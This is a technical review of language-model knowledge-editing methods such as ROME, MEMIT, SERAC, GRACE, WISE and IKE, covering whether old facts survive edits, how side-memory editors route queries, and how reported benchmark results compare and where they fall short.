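If the old fact is still in the model after an edit, something must keep it out of the answer. Holmov and colleagues looked for this mechanism in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 by measuring how much each layer's MLP and attention outputs raised the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution about 35 times larger than normal. Later attention layers raised the new object's score far more than they had raised the old object's before the edit, while later MLP layers behaved much as before. In Llama 3.2, the extra attention contribution appeared only around layers 19 to 21, well after the edited layer.

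In their account, ROME writes an unusually strong signal at the end of the subject's name. Later attention layers concentrate on this signal and carry it to the end of the prompt, so the old fact has little influence on the answer. The mask removed the extra attention output but barely changed the later MLP layers.

They also applied the mask while ROME was making its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, which is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. The fall is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because ROME calculates its update so that the whole matrix returns the new value, and blocking any tenth of the matrix would disturb that calculation. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the fall is due to these particular weights.

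The attention account also has a gap. What an attention head adds at the end of the prompt depends on how heavily it weights each earlier token and on what it copies from that token. A stronger value at "Needle" would increase the head's output even if its attention to that token stayed the same, so the measurements of output can't distinguish a change in attention from a change in value.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured the attention weights themselves and found that they do change. They were studying a side effect of editing, in which a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". On questions like this, about a different relation of the edited subject, unedited GPT-J ranked the true answer above the edit's new object in 79.7% of cases. This fell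 to 11.9% after ROME and 17.4% after MEMIT.

The probability of the new object on these questions correlated (0.62) with how far the attention weights at the end of the prompt had moved from their original values. The researchers then restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one type of question and by 90% on another, so the changed attention was a cause of the errors.

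Another result from the same study seems to conflict with the idea that edits succeed through excess attention. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the editing process to restrain the heads whose attention had shifted most, the errors fell considerably and edit success dropped by only 0.19%. The two findings are compatible if an edit needs some extra attention but much less than ROME normally produces. Wang and colleagues only limited the shift, and only in some heads, so they didn't test what would happen with no shift at all.

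### Edits that revert

If an edit only hides the old fact, the right prompt might bring it back without changing the weights again. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that prompt, the edited model answers Biden again.

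The experiment tested seven editors with three kinds of text before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question like the one about Biden. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the edited Llama 3 8B returned the old answer.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
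| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues first kept only facts that the unedited model answered correctly, so every edit changed a fact the model already had. They then kept only cases that had already reverted after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The table therefore shows that reversion happens and how editors compare on difficult cases, but not what share of all edits revert.

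All of these prompts also contain the old answer. A model that reads "Joe Biden" several times may repeat the name whether or not it still stores him as president. Placing an unrelated politician's name before the prompt would be a useful control. If the model repeated that name as often as it repeats Biden's, the reversions would be evidence of copying rather than surviving knowledge.

The researchers' internal measurements leave the same question open. At the end of the subject's name, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers. The old answer overtook it only at the end of the prompt, in later layers, where a few attention heads added the old answer. Switching off these heads in the ROME-edited Llama model reduced the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%. ROME doesn't change these heads, so they may well hold part of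 the old fact. But they may just copy a name from earlier in the prompt, since their output depends on what the prompt contains.

In the mask study, later attention helps produce the new answer, while here it helps produce the old one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because later attention layers bring in information from anywhere in the prompt, and in these tests the prompt contains both an edited subject and a direct mention of its old object.

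### Undoing some edits and keeping others

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* avoids both of these weaknesses. Its reversal method builds on earlier work in which removing the strongest components of an edited matrix moved a model's answers back towards their original state. The method has access to the edited model and a list of the subjects and relations to restore, but not to the original model or the old answers, so any old answer that returns must come from what is left in the edited model.

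The researchers made 100 edits to each model and tried to reverse 50 of them. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token matched the unedited model's, and an edit as preserved if the next token matched the edited model's. The percentages below are for CounterFact.

| Editor and model | Reversed facts matching the unedited model | Remaining edits preserved |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 96 | 74 |
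| ROME, Mistral 7B | 84 | 90 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 82 | 84 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 62 | 70 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 59 | 55 |

Before reversal, the edited models matched the unedited ones on 21% to 47% of the facts to be reversed. Some agreement is normal because the test uses reworded prompts, and an edit doesn't always change the next word on those.

This is better evidence of survival than the mask study, because nothing in the procedure indicates which answer used to be correct. Recovery is clearly less complete for MEMIT than for ROME, and worst in Llama 3. The researchers attribute MEMIT's weaker results to the way it spreads each edit over several layers. Changing several layers may also destroy more of the old fact, and these scores don't separate the two explanations.

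Two of their examples show the difference between restoring a fact and restoring a model's behaviour. After reversal, Llama 3 again named Swedish as the language of "Du gamla, du fria", the Swedish national anthem. In the other example, an edit had made GPT-2 XL continue "Sal Mosca is incredible at" with "singing opera". Reversal restored its original continuation, which described him as a great coach. Mosca was a jazz pianist, so the original continuation was also wrong and there was no correct fact to recover.

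### Facts the model can repeat but not use

The multi-hop failures that He and colleagues found in GPT-J also fit the view that old facts survive, though they are more ambiguous evidence. Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and someone asks which country the world's tallest building is in. He and colleagues argue that the model looks up the country only after the edited layer. If so, it has to rely on later layers that ROME didn't change.

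Edits to the second fact worked slightly better when ROME made them in later layers, with two-hop accuracy rising from 3.9% at layer 5 to 10.0% at layer 20. If the unchanged layers still hold the old country, most wrong answers should be "United Arab Emirates", and a count showing this would be direct evidence that the old fact survives.

Edits to the first fact led to a different error. When ROME changed the world's tallest building to the Eiffel Tower, the model sometimes answered the question about the country with "Eiffel Tower". To measure how often this blocked a correct answer, the researchers excluded the intermediate answer and took the model's next choice. For edits at layer 5, this raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121, compared with a rise from 121 to only 125 in the unedited model. The edited models could often find the right country but ranked the new object above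 it.

He and colleagues suggest that ROME adds a competing signal and leaves the original knowledge in place. They found that after an edit, the old answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the old knowledge remains, because a well-known country could be among the top ten for many questions about location, whether or not the model connects it with the building in question.

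An edited model can also fail simpler tests of the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) tested nine editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits each. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and in one test the edited model was asked whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5 7B, the model gave the new object in 93.4% of CounterFact completions but judged the new statement true only 37.3% of the time.

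A model might reject the new statement because it still believes the old fact ("French"), because it tends to answer "false", or because the instruction before the statement weakens the edit. The test doesn't include the old fact, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Asking the same model to judge the statement with "French" would help, as would probing the model's internal states, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* does.

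In another test, Liu and colleagues added "not" to the end of the sentence. Llama 3, edited with MEMIT, gave the new object in 69.4% of negated CounterFact sentences, compared with 98.2% of ordinary ones. They argue that editing methods link the subject directly to the new object and largely ignore the words in between. The tendency to call the Eiffel Tower's colour "New York" is consistent with this. But on a set of counterfactual Wikidata edits, the same model and method gave the new object in only 6.2% of negated sentences, compared with 77.5% of ordinary ones, so their statement that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets is exaggerated.

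A crude link of this kind would explain how an edit can succeed without replacing anything. The model can produce "English" after the actress's name while everything else it has stored about her, including facts that imply she spoke French, stays unchanged.

### Removing the old fact during the edit

If leftover knowledge of the old fact competes with the new one, removing it should make edits work better. *CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) adds this removal step to MEMIT and the related editor PMET. An earlier method trains a model to forget the old fact before editing in the new one, but CoME does both in the same update.

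Besides MEMIT's target $z$ for the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, CoME finds the vector $\delta'$ that would push that state towards the *old* object. Part of this vector, $\delta''$, is shared with the push towards the new object, and Jung and colleagues assume that it carries general language ability. CoME subtracts only the rest:

$$z' = z - \alpha(\delta' - \delta'')$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the removal. To protect other facts, CoME applies the subtraction only to the 20% of entries where it is largest.

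After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, CoME raised MEMIT's efficacy by half a point, to 99.4%, and its paraphrase accuracy by 2.5 points, to 91.1%, but specificity fell by half a point. On Llama 3, both gains were under one point. On zsRE with the same model, CoME slightly lowered MEMIT's efficacy and paraphrase accuracy.

Such small gains could mean that the old fact rarely interferes with a direct question, as one would expect if MEMIT already suppresses it. They could also reflect CounterFact's scoring, which only compares the two objects, so lowering the old object's probability improves the score even if the model is no more likely to give the new answer. Jung and colleagues didn't test whether the old facts could come back, and subtracting a vector from one hidden state doesn't guarantee that those facts are gone from other layers.

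Unlike MEMIT, however, CoME requires the user to specify which old object to remove. The Glibberthorn plant has no earlier place of growth, so there is nothing to subtract, and without the subtraction CoME is just ordinary MEMIT.

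## How do SERAC, GRACE and WISE add or change facts without altering the original weights?

With a side-memory editor, the old answer survives by design, so an edit works only if the editor recognises the right queries.

A request can change a fact the model already has, such as Lionel Messi's team, from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It can also add a first fact about someone the model has no facts about, for instance that Leighanna Smith, the invented film director from the Entity Inferences test, was born in Lisbon.

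### SERAC: stored text and a second model

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which puts three parts around an existing model. The first is a list of edits in plain text, such as "Which team does Lionel Messi play for? Inter Miami". The second is a scope classifier, a small network that estimates the probability that a stored edit affects the answer to a query. The third is a counterfactual model, a small language model that takes a stored edit and the query as input and answers as if the edit were true.

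For a query $x$, the classifier $g$ scores every stored edit, and SERAC selects the edit $z^*$ with the highest score. If $f$ is the original model and $c$ the counterfactual model, the answer is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} c(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The question "What is Messi's club?" should score highly against the stored text about his team, so the counterfactual model takes both as input and answers "Inter Miami". The original model still stores Paris Saint-Germain, but this doesn't affect the answer because that model doesn't process the question. The edit about Smith works the same way, because the stored text supplies her birthplace.

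Both small networks need training on a large set of example edits, each paired with queries that the edit should affect and queries that it shouldn't. This training doesn't involve the model that SERAC will edit. Mitchell and colleagues moved a trained SERAC between T5 language models of different sizes, and its scores barely changed.

The original tests of SERAC applied ten edits at once to a T5 model with 770 million parameters. SERAC gave the new answer to 98.6% of reworded questions, compared with 82.3% for MEND, and changed 0.9% of unrelated answers, compared with 18.7% for MEND. On a harder set, which included implied facts and true-or-false questions, SERAC was right 91.3% of the time and MEND 47.8%.

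Another test kept the classifier but replaced the counterfactual model with the original model, which was given the stored edit. Success on the harder set fell to 27.8%, probably because this T5 model had not been trained to use such text. SERAC's results therefore depend on its trained counterfactual model as well as its classifier.

### GRACE: stored hidden states

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, store edits as vectors inside the model instead. GRACE adds a codebook to one layer, and each entry has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. The key is the hidden state that enters the layer at the end of the prompt, so unlike a ROME key, which stands for the subject, it also reflects the relation and the wording.

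When a new hidden state arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key and measures the distance $d$ to it:

$$h^{(l)} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d\big(h^{(l-1)}, k_i\big) < \epsilon_i \\ f^{(l)}\big(h^{(l-1)}\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Inside the radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Outside it, the layer $f^{(l)}$ runs as usual.

To make the Messi edit, GRACE saves the hidden state at the end of "Lionel Messi plays for" as a key. It then uses 100 steps of gradient descent to find a value that makes the later layers produce "Inter Miami". The Smith edit works the same way, because an invented name still produces a hidden state and the search for the value uses only the prompt and the new answer.

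GRACE also avoids MEMIT's problem with several facts about one subject, because prompts about Leighanna Smith's birthplace and profession normally have different keys and can each have their own value.

What happens to a new edit depends on how close it is to an existing entry. Suppose hidden states are points on a line, every entry starts with a radius of 1, and the Messi key is at 0.

- If the next edit is at 5, GRACE adds a separate entry.
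- If it is at 1.2 and has the same answer, GRACE expands the Messi entry to cover it.
- If it is at 1.2 and has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and gives both a radius of 0.6, half the distance between them.

This last rule, which Hartvigsen and colleagues call a split, prevents two answers from applying to the same point, but it can also undo part of an earlier edit. A rewording of the Messi question at −0.8 was inside the original radius of 1 but is outside the new radius of 0.6, so the model goes back to answering it with "Paris Saint-Germain".

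Hartvigsen and colleagues first tested GRACE on a T5 model with 60 million parameters. After 1,000 zsRE edits, the model's score on the edited questions rose from 0.31 to 0.96, measured by word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on questions from its original task fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. GRACE used 137 codebook entries for these edits. However, the 1,000 edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, so GRACE had already received every wording in this test.

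A separate test used rewordings that GRACE had not received. With a starting radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries, and 60% of the rewordings fell within the radius of an entry. Larger radii covered more rewordings but interfered more with other questions.

Another experiment compared GRACE and ROME at correcting 1,392 false sentences from biographies in GPT-2 XL. GRACE lowered the model's perplexity on the corrected sentences from 132.7 to 7.1, while ROME lowered it only to 103.8. This comparison favours GRACE somewhat, since ROME's format suits short facts better than whole sentences.

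### WISE: an edited copy of a matrix

ROME changes the second matrix of an MLP layer. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves this matrix, $W$, unchanged and edits a copy, $W'$, called the side memory. The copy comes from a late layer, such as layer 27 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B.

For each query, WISE measures how much difference the edited copy would make. If $k(x)$ is the vector that enters the matrix for query $x$, the measure is

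$$\Delta_{\text{act}}(x) = \|(W' - W)\,k(x)\|$$

WISE uses the copy if $\Delta_{\text{act}}$ is above a threshold and the original matrix otherwise. The threshold is the lowest $\Delta_{\text{act}}$ that any edit produced when WISE stored it.

Keeping the original matrix unchanged protects other subjects only when the routing is correct. In the two-number memory, let the original be $W = [5, 3]$ and the edited copy be $W' = [8, 3]$. Their outputs differ by 3 for the edited key $(1,0)$ and by 0 for the key $(0,1)$. If the threshold is 2, the first query uses the copy and the second still gets the original answer. But for another subject with the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, the difference is $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, so that query also uses the copy, and its answer changes from 5.8 to 8.2.

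WISE therefore trains the routing and the fact together. Gradient descent makes the new answer more likely while pushing $\Delta_{\text{act}}$ above 20 for edits and below 5 for a sample of irrelevant text, with a gap of at least 10 between them. These are training targets, and a particular query can still miss them. As with GRACE, the objective contains no old answer, so the Messi and Smith edits go through the same steps.

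Thousands of edits in one matrix would interfere with one another, so WISE divides them into groups, usually two, and gives each group its own copy of the matrix. The edits in each group can change only a random 20% of the numbers in their copy. To merge the copies, WISE discards small changes, picks the dominant direction for each number (increase or decrease) and averages the changes in that direction. Two random selections overlap in about 4% of the matrix. This overlap turned out to help, as efficacy with five groups was 73% when the selections could overlap and 64% when they couldn't.

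Wang and colleagues compared the editors on Llama 2 7B after 1,000 zsRE edits. MEMIT received all the edits in one batch, while the other two received them one at a time. The scores are percentages.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one batch | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| GRACE | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 77 | 72 | 100 |

These scores combine modification and insertion, since the zsRE edits that Rosati and colleagues checked included many of both. GRACE could not have reached 93% if it failed whenever there was no old fact to replace. However, the benchmark doesn't include invented people as a separate group, so we can learn little from it about subjects like Leighanna Smith.

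### Recognising the right query

None of these editors needs an old object, but each needs some way to match a later question to the stored edit.

| Editor | What it stores | How it recognises a query | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | The edit as text | A trained classifier compares the texts | A separate small model |
| GRACE | A key, a value and a radius | Distance between hidden states | The original model with one hidden state replaced |
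| WISE | Changes to a copied matrix | Size of the difference the copy makes | The original model with the copied matrix |

A subject's familiarity could still matter. GRACE and WISE rely on the edited model's own representations, and if that model represents unfamiliar names poorly, its representation of "Leighanna Smith" might be close to those of other invented people. SERAC relies on its classifier's representations instead, so it could handle a name well that the edited model doesn't know, or handle badly one that the edited model does know. The original experiments don't compare familiar and invented subjects, so they don't show how much familiarity matters.

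SERAC's errors come mostly from the classifier. On the harder question set, it recognised 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of questions that required some reasoning about the edit. When it chose the right edit, the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of those harder questions correctly.

The classifier also has to reject closely related questions that the edit shouldn't affect. It rejected 96.7% of them, but only 70.6% of such statements in a fact-checking task. Many of those statements differed from the edit only in a number or a date, such as 105,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States instead of 111,000. A wrong match usually leads to a wrong answer, because the counterfactual model has little knowledge of its own and would have answered only 4.2% of the closely related questions correctly.

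GRACE has the opposite problem and rejects too many inputs. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, its accuracy on paraphrases was only 36% even after a single edit. Over 15 sequential edits, they found that splits shrank the radii quickly, while rewordings remained too far from their keys. Starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all gave the same pattern.

They conclude that the hidden state at the last token of a prompt poorly represents the prompt's meaning in models like Llama. GRACE had done better on T5, which has a separate encoder for the question, and that may explain why the original results looked more promising. High specificity is also easy to achieve when an entry responds to almost no prompts, because it can't affect the answers to unrelated questions.

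WISE recognises rewordings much better, but routing gets harder as edits accumulate. One version, WISE-Retrieve, keeps several side memories and uses the one with the largest $\Delta_{\text{act}}$. After 3,000 edits, it chose the correct memory only about 60% of the time. With the correct choice supplied, the average of efficacy, paraphrase accuracy and specificity rose from 73% to 82%. Training each new memory to ignore some earlier edits raised the share of correct choices to nearly 88%.

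Routing doesn't account for all of WISE's failures, since its efficacy was only 75% even with the correct memory. Training the router also makes edits harder to write. After 1,000 edits, removing the routing term from the training objective raised efficacy from 77% to 84% but lowered specificity from 100% to 72%.

Some of the remaining errors concern obscure subjects. WISE was meant to make Llama 2 say that the Panzer 58 tank entered service in 1957, but the model answered 1953. It also gave the language of the Garowe Principles as "Dutchian" instead of "Persian". Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to the difficulty of storing facts about rare entities. But these are selected failures, and without the failure rate for familiar subjects, they can't show that rarity was the cause.

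### What a stored answer implies about a new person

Once the model answers "Lisbon" when asked where Smith was born, it should ideally also answer "Portugal" when asked for her country of birth. The three editors handle this second question differently.

SERAC can answer this question if its classifier classifies the birthplace edit as relevant and its counterfactual model encodes the fact that Lisbon is in Portugal. The larger original model may encode more geography, but SERAC doesn't use that model here. SERAC also retrieves only one edit per query, so it can't combine two stored facts. If another edit gave Smith's current home, SERAC would have trouble answering whether she still lives in the city of her birth.

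GRACE usually can't make the connection. The question about the country has its own hidden state, and if this lies outside the radius, the original model answers without any information about Smith. If it lies inside, GRACE supplies the value for "Lisbon", which is a city rather than a country. Hartvigsen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an edit that changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID but leaves the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

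WISE still uses the large model, so later layers could in principle derive the country from the edited fact. However, an edit at layer 27 leaves only a few layers to do this, and even edits at layer 5 of GPT-J often failed on two-step questions.

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to this with a dataset called Temporal. Each edit pairs a subject with a paragraph written by GPT-4, and the test checks whether the edited model assigns a high enough probability to a real Wikipedia passage about that subject. Unedited GPT-J did so for 21% of the passages. After 75 edits, the figure was 28% with GRACE, 37% with WISE and 27% with MEMIT, which again received its edits in one batch.

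They describe Temporal as covering entities that emerged after 2019, but their sample edit is about self-driving cars. Another paper that uses the dataset gives the example of Adam Silver, who has been commissioner of the National Basketball Association since 2014. Results on Temporal show that WISE can carry a description over to new text better than GRACE, but some of the subjects were already familiar.

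### Later editors and larger tests

Researchers have since concentrated on improving the recognition step. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) adds a second matrix, initially all zeros. For each edit, MEMOIR selects 4,096 of the matrix's 14,336 columns in Llama 3 8B, based on which inputs to the layer are strongest, and writes the fact only in those columns. It then saves the selection as a fingerprint of the prompt. A later query uses the matrix only if its fingerprint shares at least 40% of its columns with a saved one. Two random selections would share about 29%, so the threshold isn't far above chance, but it separated related and unrelated prompts well in the paper's tests.

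Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, keep GRACE's codebook but change how a query finds its entry. HoReN compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. Before the comparison, it also moves the query vector $q$ slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles. With the keys as the rows of $K$, and "norm" meaning that a vector is rescaled to length 1, the step is

$$p = \text{softmax}(\beta\, qK^T), \qquad q \leftarrow \text{norm}\big((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\text{norm}(pK)\big)$$

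The weights $p$ favour the most similar keys, $\beta$ controls how strongly they do so, and $\gamma$ sets how far the query moves. This movement can bring a reworded question close enough to its entry, but moving queries too far would bring unrelated questions close too. Fang and colleagues prove that repeated steps in the standard version of this process bring every query to a fixed point made from the stored keys. HoReN therefore takes only one partial step.

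Both papers report results on Llama 3 8B after 1,000 sequential zsRE edits. Each cell gives efficacy, paraphrase accuracy and specificity in percent.

| Editor | MEMOIR's experiment | HoReN's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100 / 37 / 100 | 99 / 2 / 100 |
| WISE | 66 / 64 / 100 | 55 / 54 / 99 |
| AlphaEdit | 84 / 77 / 56 | 98 / 92 / 78 |
| MEMOIR | 94 / 85 / 100 | not tested |
| HoReN | not tested | 99 / 84 / 100 |

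The two new editors, MEMOIR and HoReN, have much better paraphrase accuracy than GRACE without losing specificity. But GRACE scored 37% in one experiment and 2% in the other, on the same model and benchmark. *MEMOIR* reports the best of three starting radii for GRACE, so different settings may explain part of the gap. AlphaEdit's scores also differ by up to 22 points between the experiments, so a small difference between MEMOIR and HoReN is meaningless.

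In these comparisons, *WISE* and *MEMOIR* both test DEFER, a simplified version of SERAC that trains a one-layer network in place of SERAC's counterfactual language model. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, DEFER's efficacy was 3% in *WISE* and 57% in *MEMOIR*. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how SERAC would perform.

The advantage over weight editing becomes clearer with more edits. After 15,000 edits to Llama 3, the weight-editing method AlphaEdit had dropped to 2% on both efficacy and paraphrase accuracy. MEMOIR had an efficacy of 87% and a paraphrase accuracy of 78%, while WISE had fallen to 43% and 41%. GRACE's efficacy was still 99%, but its paraphrase accuracy was 28%.

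In its largest test, HoReN made 50,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B. Efficacy, paraphrase accuracy and specificity all stayed above 89%, and their combined score was at least 0.93 throughout, compared with 0.51 for WISE by the end of its run. HoReN also performed well on other models. After 1,000 edits, its paraphrase accuracy was 93% on Qwen2.5 7B and 90% on a model with 32 billion parameters.

The specificity scores near 100% come from zsRE's unrelated questions, which are an easy test. Fang and colleagues also tested HoReN on WikiBigEdit, where the specificity questions share subjects and relations with the edits, and report that it improved on earlier editors there too.

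MindBridge, by Li and colleagues, stores facts in a separate network that several language models can use. They train BERT, a small text encoder, to fill in missing parts of the new triples and to distinguish edited facts from others. A second small network turns BERT's output into a vector that goes in front of the prompt. Replacing the language model requires retraining only this second network.

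BERT can be trained on a triple about an invented person just as it can on any other triple. Li and colleagues tested MindBridge on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 with zsRE and CounterFact, and report that it performed well with tens of thousands of edits. But these benchmarks don't separate known subjects from invented ones, and neither do the zsRE tests of MEMOIR and HoReN.

### Undoing an edit

Because the original weights never change, removing an edit's entry can be enough to undo it. If someone deletes the text about Inter Miami from SERAC's list, and no other edit matches the question, the original model answers "Paris Saint-Germain" again. Deleting the entry about Smith restores whatever answer the model gave about her birthplace before. Attempts to reverse ROME and MEMIT edits without the original weights only partly succeeded.

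Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that users can detach GRACE's codebook, inspect it and undo edits in it. But an expanded entry can hold several edits with the same answer, so deleting it undoes all of them. And after a split, deleting the newer entry doesn't restore the older one's radius. In the example on the line, the Messi entry would keep its radius of 0.6 and still miss the rewording at −0.8 unless someone also restored the radius.

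If an edited fact changes again, the user may need to delete the old entry first. Suppose Messi joins another club and a user edits exactly the same prompt. The distance between the two keys is zero, so GRACE's published rule, taken literally, gives both entries a radius of zero and neither applies.

In WISE, discarding the whole side memory is easy and restores the original model exactly. Removing one edit is harder because, after merging, each number in the copied matrix may contain parts of several edits. To drop the fact about Messi and keep the one about Smith, a user would probably have to rebuild the copy from the remaining edits. MindBridge has a similar limitation because its facts share the weights of one encoder.

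MEMOIR's edits also share columns, but each edit has a saved fingerprint that can be deleted. Without the fingerprint for the Messi edit, the model would normally use the original matrix to answer the question about him, though traces of the edit would remain in the added matrix. To keep SERAC's list from growing too long, Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a new model to imitate the whole system and then clearing the list. SERAC could lose its advantage this way, because the edits would then be in the new model's weights, with no separate entries to remove.

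## What can be done by stating the fact in the prompt?

SERAC passes a stored edit and the question to a small second model. A large language model can often use the text of an edit directly, so the simplest edit is to put "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami" before the question. This works only if the model follows the prompt even when its weights alone would produce a different answer.

### IKE's worked examples

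Models tend to apply a bare statement too widely. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) found that when the prompt held only the new fact, GPT-J often gave the new object a higher probability than the correct one for other subjects too. Their method, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), therefore starts the prompt with 32 worked examples, each with a new fact, a test prompt and the right completion. The table shows the three kinds of example for an edit that makes the composer Sylvano Bussotti play jazz instead of opera.

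| Kind of example | Number | Test prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: repeat the new fact | 4 | What does Sylvano Bussotti play? They play | jazz |
| Update: apply it to a rewording | 12 | Sylvano Bussotti performs | jazz |
| Retain: ignore it for another subject | 16 | The genre played by Fritz Kreisler is | violin |

IKE takes its examples from CounterFact records outside the test set. A small network turns each record into a vector, and IKE picks the records closest to the requested edit and orders them so that the closest come last.

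For the Messi edit, the examples in the prompt would probably be records about other athletes' teams. The text "New Fact: Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. Prompt: Messi's club is" follows them, and the model should continue with "Inter Miami". If the prompt is instead about Marquinhos, who played with Messi in Paris, the retain examples should lead the model to answer "Paris Saint-Germain" as before.

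For the invented director, the prompt ends with "New Fact: Leighanna Smith was born in Lisbon. Prompt: The birthplace of Leighanna Smith is", and the model should continue with "Lisbon". The template stays the same, but the search for examples has to change slightly, because Zheng and colleagues encode the old object along with the new one and Smith has no old birthplace. A user would have to leave it out or use the model's guess, which could change which examples are chosen but not the stated fact.

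Choosing the examples at random lowered GPT-J's specificity from 77.0% to 45.0%, while efficacy stayed at 100%. One possible reason is that the expected answer to CounterFact's specificity questions is the edited fact's old object, so a search that includes this object can return retain examples that contain the answer.

The original results, from 2,000 CounterFact edits, are in percent. OPT-175B is a model with 175 billion parameters.

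| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, new fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| OPT-175B, new fact alone | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

On GPT-J, IKE was no better than ROME by these measures. Zheng and colleagues report a 30-point gain in specificity, but that gain is in the average gap in probability between the old and new objects, not in the share of cases where the old object remained more probable. IKE's practical advantage is that it needs no access to the weights.

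The retain examples did most to prevent the edit from changing other facts. Without them, specificity fell to 11.5%. Removing the update examples lowered paraphrase accuracy to 73.8%, and removing the copy examples made little difference.

### Why attention can use a fact about an unknown name

ROME has to store a fact in a matrix and rely on the subject's key to retrieve it. When the fact is in the prompt, attention can fetch it from the text. In each attention head, the current position has a query vector $q$, and each token $j$ up to that position has an attention key $k_j$ and an attention value $v_j$. (These are not the keys and values of the MLP layer.) With vectors of length $d$, the head returns

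$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

When a model processes the prompt "Leighanna Smith was born in Lisbon. The birthplace of Leighanna Smith is", the hidden state at "Lisbon" can, after a few layers, include information from the words before it. Its attention key can then match a query about Smith's birthplace. If $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is 3 for "Lisbon" and 0 for two other tokens, "Lisbon" gets an attention weight of 0.91, and the head mostly copies the value vector at "Lisbon" to the end of the prompt.

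The model computes all of these vectors from the prompt, so its weights don't need to hold anything about Smith. It has to match the two mentions of her name, which it can do from the tokens. It also needs general knowledge, for instance that "born in" and "birthplace" express the same relation.

This account is simplified, but experiments support its main point. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on new storms, television series and invented people nearly doubled when their definitions were in the prompt. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026) trained models on text with anonymised names, which removed the main way of learning facts about particular entities. These models relied more on evidence in the prompt than ordinary models did, and they had relative gains of up to 20–25% when that evidence was imperfect.

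Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, come closest to comparing real and invented subjects under the same conditions. They gave nine open models triples based on Czech and Slovak local knowledge and asked them to write each set as ordinary sentences. Some triples were true, some were false combinations of real entities, and some contained invented entities. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences expressed the triples. The average ratings were 4.49 for true triples, 4.46 for invented entities and 4.44 for false combinations.

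Invented names therefore hardly hurt the models' performance. However, rewriting a triple is easier than answering a reworded question about it. The smallest models also did little better than chance at telling the three kinds of triple apart, so many of the true facts were probably new to them too.

A prompt can also hold several facts about one subject because each fact has its own tokens, whereas in ROME they have to share a single value. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 2,067 dated facts, such as Tom Brady's team in 2019 and in 2020, adding the facts about each person in date order. With IKE, the oldest fact ended up with 88% of the probability it had when first added, compared with 0.08% with ROME.

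### Insertions and modifications in RippleEdits

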